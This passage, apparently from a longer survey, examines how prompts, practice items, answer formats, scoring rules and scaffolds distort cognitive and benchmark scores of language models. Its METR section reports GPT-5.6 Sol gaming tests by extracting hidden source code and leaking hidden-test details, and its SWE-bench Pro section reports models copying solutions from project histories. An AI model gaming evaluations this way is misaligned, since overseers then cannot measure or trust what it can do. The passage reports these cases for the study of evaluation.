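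The other two models, Gemma and Llama, did worse on 3-back after practice with feedback than after reading a demonstration. Gemma fell by 5 points to 31%, and Llama fell by 31 points to 62%. On 2-back, Gemma rose by 4 points to 61% and Llama stayed at 99%. A tester who had used only practice with feedback, reasonably expecting it to work as it does for people, would have badly underestimated Llama on 3-back.

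Hu and Lewis do not establish why this happened. One possible reason is that the practice did not closely resemble the test. In the 2-back transcript, the model receives all four letters together and answers for all of them at once, whereas in the test it receives one letter at a time. The long demonstration had the same format as the test. Another possible reason is that practice fills the prompt with the model's own mistakes, which can lead to more mistakes, as Gemma's drift shows.

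### Short lists and long lists

The Stroop task poses a similar problem of staying on task, and researchers have tried it on newer models. A person sees the names of colours printed in coloured ink and must name the ink colour while ignoring the word, so the right answer for BLUE in red ink is "red". Because people read automatically, they are slower when the word and the ink colour don't match, but they remain accurate even on long lists.

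Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images containing between one and forty words. According to the PNAS Nexus news release *AI fails classic attention test* (June 2026), GPT-4o named the ink colour correctly for 91% of mismatched words in lists of five, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude's accuracy held steady up to twenty words and fell to 24% at forty. When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones dropped almost to zero. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude at forty words, probably for mixed lists.

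The study's other conditions show that the models could see the colours, keep their place in a long list and follow an instruction to name the ink. Dolan reports that they named the ink almost perfectly when the list consisted of strings of the letter X. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, accuracy also stayed excellent on long lists where word and ink agreed, and the models could read the words almost perfectly. They failed when the word named a different colour from the ink, and Patel told Dolan that they then went back to reading the words.

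The instruction was equally clear for five words and for forty, but standardising it only ensured a correct start, much as with Gemma on 2-back. This is one reason to be careful with practice items, which are nearly always short. A model that passes a five-word practice list has shown that it understands the instruction, but not that it will still be following it at the fortieth word.

Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack a mechanism for maintaining a goal while suppressing an automatic response. Patel also said that models which wrote and ran code tended to solve the task perfectly, but that this defeats its purpose, just as a person could cheat by blurring their vision. The same disagreement arose over letter-string analogies, and in both cases whether to allow code depends on the claim being tested. Success with code shows that a low Stroop score is a poor guide to whether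 a model with ordinary tools could label the colours in an image, but not that the model can suppress the habit of reading. Patel says, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task", and expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists.

The news release reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, so the problem is less likely to have been peculiar to GPT-4o and the older Claude, although all these models have since had successors. The experiment varied the length of the list, so it does not show whether a reminder halfway through or a longer demonstration would have kept the models on task.

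### When the help contains a strategy

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) present CognitivEval, a program that runs psychological experiments on language models with many versions of each prompt. For each task, it combines three versions of the instructions (the original and two paraphrases written by GPT-4o) with ten layouts that differ in punctuation, spacing and capital letters, giving 30 prompts. They ran five classic experiments on six models whose weights anyone can download.

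On the harder tasks, scores varied considerably from one prompt to another, and sometimes the order of the models changed. When Qwen2-7B beat Llama 3.1 8B by at least 10 percentage points with one prompt, the probability that Llama would win by at least as much with a different prompt was 0.16. A single fixed wording would have made the comparison repeatable, but the winner would sometimes have depended on which wording the tester chose. De Langis and colleagues therefore average over all 30 prompts.

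One of their tasks, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, shows how changing the wording can cause problems. The test-taker matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, without being told which of these is the rule. The examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect", and changes the rule without warning after 10 to 15 cards. Adults usually find the new rule after about two cards and get about 77% of the cards right. The six models averaged between 27% and 44%.

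The three versions of the instructions contain different information. One paraphrase lists the three possible rules before the examples and warns that the rule may change at any point. The original and the other paraphrase do neither, though the solved examples name each rule. Averaging over these versions mixes the effect of wording with the effect of telling the model more about the task.

The demonstrations have a more serious flaw. In the original prompt, as the paper's appendix prints it, the example for sorting by number marks two yellow triangles as correctly matched to four green triangles. Those cards share a shape, and the correct match by number was the card with two blue crosses. The example for colour matches two red circles to one red circle, which shares both colour and shape, so it does not distinguish the two rules. If the models received the prompt as printed, the standard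 procedure gave all of them a misleading example. The paper reports no comparison with a corrected prompt, so we cannot tell how much this lowered the scores. The error shows that testers should work through their own demonstrations before using them.

In a second paper, *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models three levels of help on the same task. The first prompt followed the deliberately vague instructions given to people. The second added the possible rules and a strategy of keeping the current rule after "correct", trying another after "incorrect", and paying attention only to the last one or two messages. The third arranged all this under headings, which they expected to suit language models. The table shows the share of cards that five of the models sorted correctly. The last, Qwen3-8B, is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps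 before answering.

| Model | Instructions for people | With strategy | With strategy and headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 34% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 28% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 50% | 40% |
| Qwen2-72B | 32% | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 53% | 22% |

A test-taker who ignored the feedback and always sorted by colour would be right about a third of the time, because each rule applies to about a third of the cards. With the instructions for people, most of the models did no better than that. The strategy raised Llama 3.1 70B's score well above this level but did not change Llama 3.1 8B's score.

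The task is supposed to measure whether people work out for themselves how to respond to feedback, and the second prompt explains how. The improvement therefore does not show that the first prompt led to an underestimate of the ability to adapt to new rules. Whipple made an exception to his advice for tests of this kind, because test-takers would do some of the adapting during practice. To correct only a misunderstanding, a tester could explain that the rule changes without saying what to do next. The 2026 experiment added the rules and the strategy together, so it cannot separate their effects.

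Headings lowered some of the scores, though they should have been harmless. Qwen3-8B fell from 53% to 22%, far more than the margin of error of about 8 points on each figure. Gemma 2 27B fell from 41% to 20%, but the margins were so wide that the drop could be chance. Similarly, Lewis and Mitchell had found that a worked example made all the GPT models worse at letter-string analogies. De Langis and colleagues report that the reasoning models often failed to finish their written reasoning within 30,000 tokens and sometimes did not follow the strategy. For example, just after being told that its answer was correct, Qwen3-8B wrote that the rule might have changed. They do not report whether the headings made these problems more frequent.

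The types of error also differed between the two papers. In the 2025 paper, between 31% and 50% of responses followed the previous rule after it had changed, an error that psychologists associate with rigid thinking. In the 2026 paper, which tested the same six models, the figure was between 2% and 9% for the prompt based on the instructions for people, and most errors were of other kinds. Total scores were low in both papers, but De Langis and colleagues now reached almost the opposite diagnosis, that the models had never properly learned a rule. Researchers should check whether a pattern of errors persists under a different prompt before using it to infer what is wrong with a model.

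Qwen3-8B, a small model, is also the newest in these experiments for which researchers varied the explanation. The experiments did not include the leading models of late 2026. Those models may need less explanation, as Llama 3.1 70B needed less than Qwen 1.5 14B, but the results for Qwen3-8B are a reason not to assume that additional help is harmless.

### A dementia test with the patients' instructions

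Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024), in *Age against the machine*, gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test that doctors use to look for early signs of dementia. A score of 26 or more out of 30 counts as normal. The researchers followed the human procedure as closely as they could. The chatbots received the same instructions for each task as patients do, the scoring followed the official guidelines, and two neurologists evaluated the results.

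ChatGPT 4o scored 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 25, Gemini 1.5 scored 22, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. Dayan and colleagues concluded that almost all the models showed signs of mild cognitive impairment. They added that "older" chatbots did worse, as older patients tend to.

The models and patients were given different tasks, although the wording was the same. Patients hear the questions, while the models read them. In one test of attention, patients tap when they hear the letter A. The models read the letters and typed an asterisk or the word "tap", which some did only after an explicit instruction. For the drawing tasks, some models had to be told to make pictures out of typed characters. Dayan and colleagues considered this similar to telling a patient to use pencil and paper, but most patients have drawn with a pencil since childhood, and making a picture from punctuation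 marks is a separate skill.

The models lost many of their points on drawing. All of them failed a task that requires drawing a line through a series of points in the right order. Claude described the correct solution in words but could not draw it, so at least some of its difficulty was in producing the picture. ChatGPT 4o copied a cube only after the examiners told it to use typed characters. The cube is worth one point, and if the examiners gave credit for it, that instruction was enough to move ChatGPT 4o from the impaired range to the normal one.

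Other items assume things about the test-taker that are true of every patient. When asked where it was, Claude replied that the place would depend on the user's location, which Dayan and colleagues compared to the way people with dementia deflect questions. But a chatbot has no obvious location, unlike a patient in the room with a doctor, so its answer is at least reasonable. The supposed effect of age has a similar problem. Gemini 1.0 was an earlier product that scored lower than its successor, as one would expect if the developer had improved it, and it did not deteriorate between two tests.

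The study appeared in the journal's Christmas issue, which is traditionally humorous, and drew critical letters. In a January 2025 reply, reported in Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*, Dayan said that many respondents had taken the framing too literally, but that he and his colleagues meant the study seriously. They wanted to show how human thinking differs from the way language models process information, and to question claims that such models could fully replace doctors. BMJ Group (2024) noted in its press release that the researchers acknowledged essential differences between brains and models.

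For this narrower aim, some of the results are useful. A model that cannot draw a clock showing ten past eleven has failed, for whatever reason, at a task a doctor might give it. But the results do not support a diagnosis of impairment, because the cut-off of 26 comes from people, for whom a lost point on the clock has a known relation to disease. Giving a chatbot the same instructions as patients does not make that relation apply to the chatbot.

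Dayan and colleagues also gave the models a Stroop test. ChatGPT 4o passed the mismatched part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed it. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, Claude stayed accurate on longer lists than GPT-4o did. The two teams used different materials and possibly different releases of the models, so both results may be correct. But a reader who knew only that both teams had used "the Stroop test" could draw opposite conclusions from the two results about which model was better at it.

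### Checking comprehension

These experiments suggest several ways to check whether a model has understood a task. The simplest is to ask the model what the task is, but a correct description is weak evidence that it will carry out the task correctly. In a demonstration, Patel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten mismatched colour words without instructions. It recognised the Stroop task but got only seven of the ten right. Qwen could also repeat the explanation of 2-back but did something else instead.

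A better check requires the model to do a few items, but the items have to distinguish the right task from the likely wrong one. Success on 1-back doesn't show whether a model has understood 2-back, since every model in Hu and Lewis's study was perfect on 1-back. In their practice transcript, Qwen gave the correct verdict, "identical" or "different", on the last letter of every four-letter sequence, even though it named the wrong earlier letter about half the time. A tester who checked only that verdict would have concluded that Qwen understood the task. Hu and Lewis avoided this error by requiring both the letters and the verdicts to be right.

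The way a test records answers can hide the same misunderstanding in its main results. In the 2026 paper by de Langis and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68% on 2-back, which looks like a moderately good memory. Hu and Lewis found that the same model named the right letter only 14% of the time. The studies used different prompts, but the first also appears to have scored whether the model correctly said that two letters matched, while the second appears to have scored which letter it looked up. With Hu and Lewis's letters, a model could get 67% of the verdicts right by always answering "different".

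The pass mark matters as well. Suppose a practice item has two possible answers and the model guesses. The chance of getting two in a row right at some point in ten attempts is

$$1-\frac{144}{1024}\approx 0.86,$$

because only 144 of the 1,024 possible sequences of right and wrong answers contain no two right answers in a row. A rule of "two in a row" would let most guessers through. It is much stricter when the model has to produce several letters and verdicts for each item, as it did in Hu and Lewis's version.

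Some of the best evidence of whether a model understood the task comes from its responses during the test. If its errors fit a different task, it probably misunderstood the instruction. If they fit the right task at first and another one later, it drifted. Control items that use the same instruction without the difficulty under study, such as the strings of Xs in the Stroop experiment, help to rule out other causes. The tester can make these checks without interrupting the model, but needs responses that show more than whether the answer was right.

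Practice and comprehension checks can also change the performance being measured, as they did for Llama on 3-back. A tester working with people has little choice but to check the same person who will take the test, but can check a language model in one session and test it in a fresh one, with none of the practice in the prompt. Running the test both with and without the practice then shows whether the practice improved or worsened performance.

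## Experiments on wording, answer format and scoring

A model that understands a task can still lose marks if it doesn't give its answer in the form the tester expects, or if the person or program scoring the answer fails to recognise that it is right.

### Easier and harder ways to answer

Infants of six to nine months cannot yet talk, but they look towards an object when someone names it, so a test that required speech would miss something they know. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same effect in language models by testing each ability in an easier and a harder format.

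The researchers also compared producing an answer with choosing one. In a typical item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to work out the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In the harder format, the model wrote a free response, which the researchers read. In the easier format, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct and tempting answers, and gave credit if the correct one was more probable. They made the same comparison between formats with the digit matrices that Webb and colleagues had given GPT-3.

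The other comparison used the two grammar tests described earlier. The harder one asks the model which of two sentences is correct, and the easier one compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. In one pair, "Rachelle had bought that chair" is grammatical and the same sentence ending in "chairs" is not. Hu and Frank also tested how well models predict the last word of a passage. They measured the probability of the right word either directly after the passage or after a question about which word was likely to come next.

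They tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. These were all base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. For tasks with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the formats in log odds. If $a_e$ is accuracy in the easier format and $a_h$ accuracy in the harder one, the gap is

$$G=\ln\frac{a_e}{1-a_e}-\ln\frac{a_h}{1-a_h}.$$

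The gap tended to shrink as models got larger on all four tasks, though on the price puzzles the trend could be due to chance. The Pythia models were an exception, with a roughly constant gap on three of the tasks. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on the digit matrices and word prediction at ten points during its training. It did well in the easier format earlier in training than in the harder one. The test format therefore partly determines when a model seems to acquire an ability.

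Guessing could explain some of the gap between producing and choosing. A model that knows nothing about the price puzzles will pick the right one of two answers half the time, but it will hardly ever write the right answer unaided. If it does so 1% of the time, *G* is 4.6. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 90% when choosing and about 80% when producing, so *G* is 0.8. The gap shrinks as ability grows, even though producing an answer adds no difficulty of its own. Hu and Frank's results suggest that something like this happened. The small models slightly preferred the correct price to the tempting one, but they preferred other, stranger answers to both.

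The second comparison avoids this problem, because in both formats the grammar test offers two options and the word-prediction test measures the probability of the same word. The gap also shrank as model size increased, although the result for grammar was only just significant (*p* = 0.046). This is good evidence that questions about language can underestimate what a small base model has learned about it.

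Choosing an answer is not always easier for a model than producing one. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better when they produced answers. Hu and Frank suggest that this was because the wrong options were deliberately hard to tell from the right one.

### How far layout alone moves a score

Testers can also change a score without changing the question or the type of answer. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues reported that changing a prompt's formatting could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite that figure in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, and changed only the character that separates one demonstration from the next. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. The table gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history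 to mathematics.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 | 8.8 |

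The difference between the best and worst of 30 separators is larger than a tester would usually see. GPT-4o's result with the question mark was far from its average of 69.3%. But standard deviations of four to nine points are large enough to reverse many comparisons between models. Su and colleagues could rank any of the three smaller models first by choosing the separator.

In Hu and Frank's experiments the difference was smaller for larger models, but here it was not. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it was 29 points for the small Llama and 40 for the large one.

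One remedy was to add a line to the prompt identifying the character that separated the examples. This raised the large Llama's average on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8% and the small one's from 29.9% to 57.8%. The gains on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, were only 1.5 to 5 points. A tester who gave every model the same layout without explaining the separator would have standardised the procedure but still underestimated both Llamas on CommonsenseQA.

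Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared several kinds of prompt changes on models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that led to the model's most common answer. On questions with a fixed right answer, this share averaged 0.94 when they paraphrased the instructions, 0.87 when they changed the layout, 0.83 when they replaced the labels A to D with other symbols, and 0.49 when they changed the order of the options.

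The last figure calls for some caution. When the options are reordered, a model that always chooses the right answer will name different letters, so it would look erratic unless its letters were converted back to the original options. Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted substitute symbols, but are less explicit about reordered options. They also name only the model families, not the versions, so the results cannot show whether newer models are more consistent.

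### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompt. They scored the responses by conventional automatic methods, and again by having another language model compare each one with the correct answer.

The conventional scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, without using the text it writes. Scored this way on ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B got between 25% and 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the written answers instead, Gemma averaged 90% with a standard deviation of half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable. The average rank correlation between prompts, which is 1 when the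 models rank in the same order under every prompt, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Hu and Frank found that reading off probabilities was the easier format, but they tested base models, while Hua and colleagues tested models trained to hold conversations. A base model continues the text, so the probabilities of its next words reflect what it has learned. A conversational model may begin its answer with "The correct answer is", in which case the probability of the letter B as its first word is a poor guide to its answer. A format that helps one type of model can therefore put another at a disadvantage.

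Replacing automatic scoring with a language model judge risks marking answers too generously. Hua and colleagues had people mark 600 responses from each benchmark, and these marks largely agreed with the judge's. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge also made little difference. On a set of mathematics problems, scoring software that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

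The human marks also show that a model's average score can stay steady across prompts while its answers to individual questions change. The model got the same mark with all 12 prompts on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA, a harder science test. On the other GPQA questions, it was right with some wordings and wrong with others, and these differences could cancel out in the total.

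Hua and colleagues make a strong case that rigid scoring exaggerates prompt sensitivity, but not that it explains all of it. They varied the instructions and the answer format but not the separator between examples. Su and colleagues have some evidence that the separator also has an effect inside the model, which no scoring rule could cause. When Llama 3.1 8B had to look up an entry in a list, its response depended about 25% more strongly on the right entry with line breaks between the examples than with spaces.

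Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured the two problems separately. He gave four models seven sets of questions inside five "wrappers" that specified the form of the answer: a bare answer, labelled lines, labelled lines between markers, reasoning followed by an answer, or JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data. Across 140,000 responses, he recorded how many were correct and how many contained an answer that the software could read. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the best and worst wrappers, averaged over the seven sets.

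| Model | Difference in accuracy | Difference in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 did worst when it had to wrap its answers in JSON. It began 85% of its responses with a Markdown code fence, which the instructions forbade. The software could read only 2.8% of its answers, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%.

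The arithmetic shows how little such a score reveals. Let *r* be the share of responses that the software can read and *q* the accuracy among those. If unreadable responses count as wrong, the score is

$$A=r\,q,$$

while the true share of correct answers lies somewhere between $A$ and $A+(1-r)$. For Phi-4 with JSON, that is anywhere from 0.7% to 97.9%. Using *q* in place of *A* does not fully solve the problem, because a model may be more likely to produce a muddled response when it doesn't know the answer.

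Mehta also fitted a regression that allowed for differences between models, question sets and wrappers. A 10-point rise in readable answers was associated with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy, so readability accounted for most of the variation between wrappers. But he limited every response to 24 tokens, which leaves little room to reason before answering. Some of the unreadable responses may have been cut off by this limit.

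A company whose software needs valid JSON has good reason to give Phi-4 a low score. But if the test is meant to measure science knowledge, the required format is an auxiliary demand, and the low score underestimates what the model knows.

### Unreadable answers from newer models

Hua, Su, Mehta and their colleagues tested models that now have several successors. For models released in 2026, there is more information about unreadable answers than about sensitivity to layout.

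Simple extraction rules still fail on some of them. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a study of discussions between copies of the same model, reports that its program found no answer in 6.0% of responses from Gemma 4 31B, 4.7% from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 4.0% from Qwen3.5 4B. These rates are far below Phi-4's, but they matter when two models' scores are only a few points apart.

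The failure rate also depends on the test, and larger models do not always have lower rates. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in 12.5% of GPQA responses from Gemma 3 1B and 3.6% of those from Gemma 3 27B. For the Apertus models, the rate rose from 4.9% at 8B to 21.2% at 70B. On MMLU, the rate for the 70B Apertus model was only 2.6%.

Better extraction can almost eliminate the problem. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a procedure that uses a language model to extract the answer, with fixed patterns as a fallback. The procedure found a valid answer in 101,977 of 102,048 responses (99.9%) from seven recent systems.

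Researchers still disagree about how to score the responses that remain unreadable. That study leaves them out. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), which tests small models on mathematics, records wrong answers, unreadable answers and crashed runs separately but counts them all as incorrect. If 6% of a model's responses are unreadable and it gets 80% of the others right, it scores 80% under the first rule and 75.2% under the second. Leaving out unreadable responses can overstate a model's ability, for example if it refuses to answer the hardest questions.

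These results make it unlikely that unreadable answers greatly lower the scores of recent models when testers use a careful extraction procedure. They do not show how much the separators or wrappers in the earlier experiments would change the scores of the leading models of late 2026.

### Tests that reject correct work

Incorrect marking makes a test result unreliable, even when the prompt is clearly worded and the answer is readable. Programming benchmarks are vulnerable to this because there are many ways to write a correct program.

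SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, which it has to fix. The scoring software then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the fix works, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if its fix passes every test.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 remaining problems and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair did not need. In one case, the tests looked for a function called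 "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a model that repaired the fault using a different function name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so they were more likely than the rest to have tests that reject correct work. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. o3 could usually solve those, so few of their tests are likely to reject every correct repair, but some may accept bad ones.

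If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the flawed problems may explain some of the apparent slowdown. But 83.6% was not a strict limit, because OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the description omitted, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The same fault can thus lower the score of a model that works only from the description and give an advantage to one with earlier exposure to the project.

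OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after a second audit in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the full set. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the full set. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken therefore applies to the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified. The estimate could be too low if the filter missed broken tasks.

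The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that also covered the whole set. It found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's figure should be higher because it also includes tests that are too lenient. Leniency was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents.

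Leading models' pass rate on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain part of this, and models may also have remembered or guessed what the stricter tests required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied solutions during the test from the projects' records of past changes, and the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. A score on SWE-bench Pro can therefore be too low or too high, and the total does not show which.

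### Errors behind clear instructions

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI, has unusually thorough instructions. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) shows that the prompt explains how to run code, how many tokens the model may use and how answers are scored. The model must submit its answer as a short program that returns a value of a stated type, which avoids most of the difficulty of finding an answer in free text. If the model has used 660,000 tokens without submitting anything, the software makes it submit an answer before it reaches the one-million-token limit.

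In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the problems, Epoch released a new version in June that corrected 135 of them and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The review covered the entire benchmark, so this percentage is not inflated by a choice of difficult cases.

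Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. Scores should rise if the errors had been causing correct solutions to fail, though newer models may account for some of the increase. Such errors lower the scores of strong models most, because a weak model would have failed the problem anyway. A benchmark may therefore be adequate for several years and start to underestimate models only once they can solve the faulty items.

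### One set of runs and three time horizons

METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, and the result depended on how the evaluators counted cheating. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test has over 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

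A simple curve illustrates the idea. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

The number *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. To estimate *h* well, a tester needs tasks on which the model sometimes fails. If the model succeeds on nearly all the longest tasks, the curve crosses one half at a task length longer than any tested, and a few results can change the estimate greatly.

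METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

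| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have completed some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success overestimates the model if it could not have done so, and gives a result far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. All three estimates also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected.

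When a model succeeds by exploiting a bug, the tester does not learn whether it could have done the work, as with an unreadable answer. An unreadable answer may still contain the solution, which a better program or a human reader can often recover. But an attempt that exploited a bug contains no honest solution, so the tester would have to run the task again after fixing the bug or making the rules clearer. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might have produced a more useful estimate.

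METR still had to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and would not make fully automated AI research possible.

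## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model fixed

On its own, a language model can only produce text. It depends on its scaffold to open a spreadsheet, search the web or use something it found an hour earlier. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: showing the model its surroundings, choosing what goes into each prompt, running the loop, carrying out the model's actions, storing files and progress, and catching errors. A tester can change any of these without changing the model, and several teams did so in 2026.

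### Two ways to run one task

ReAct, a simple and common scaffold, runs the loop of commands and results described earlier and has the model write out its reasoning before each command. For example, a task might include a spreadsheet of books and ask for the average price of those that won a particular prize. The model writes that it should look at the file first, then opens it. Once it can see the titles, it searches the web for the prizewinners, and it continues this way until it submits a number.

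Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, break one turn of such a loop into three steps. In simplified notation, they are

$$p=C(s),\quad a=M(p),\quad s'=U(s,a).$$

The state *s* holds everything the scaffold has stored so far, including the history, the files and the remaining budget. A procedure *C* turns the state into a prompt *p*, and the model *M* responds with an action *a*. A second procedure, *U*, carries out the action and adds the result to the state, which becomes *s′* for the next turn. The model is involved only in choosing the action. If *C* leaves an earlier search result out of the prompt, the model cannot use it, however capable it is.

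A scaffold that separates planning from execution first gives the model the question without any tools, so the model can only write a plan, such as to open the spreadsheet, list the titles, look up the winners and average their prices. The scaffold then gives the same model the plan and the tools in a fresh prompt, and the model carries out the plan. The plan keeps the model focused on the goal during a long task, but the model writes it before seeing the spreadsheet and may rely on a price column that doesn't exist.

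### Three scaffolds and five models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared these two scaffolds with a third. In the third, a planner suggests the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back. The model under test fills all three roles. The rater has no answer key, so any correction has to come from the model.

The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 139 questions, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, and planned three attempts at each question for every combination of model and scaffold, for a total of 6,255 runs. He pre-registered the study, publishing his predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. The table shows accuracy on Level 2, excluding runs cut short by a software fault.

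| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Opus had the largest gap between its scores with the best and worst scaffolds, at 28 points, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6. The scaffold that had models plan first raised Gemini's score by 17 points but lowered Haiku's, and on Level 1 it cut Haiku's accuracy from 46% to 23%. A tester who chose that scaffold because it worked well for Gemini would have badly underestimated Haiku.

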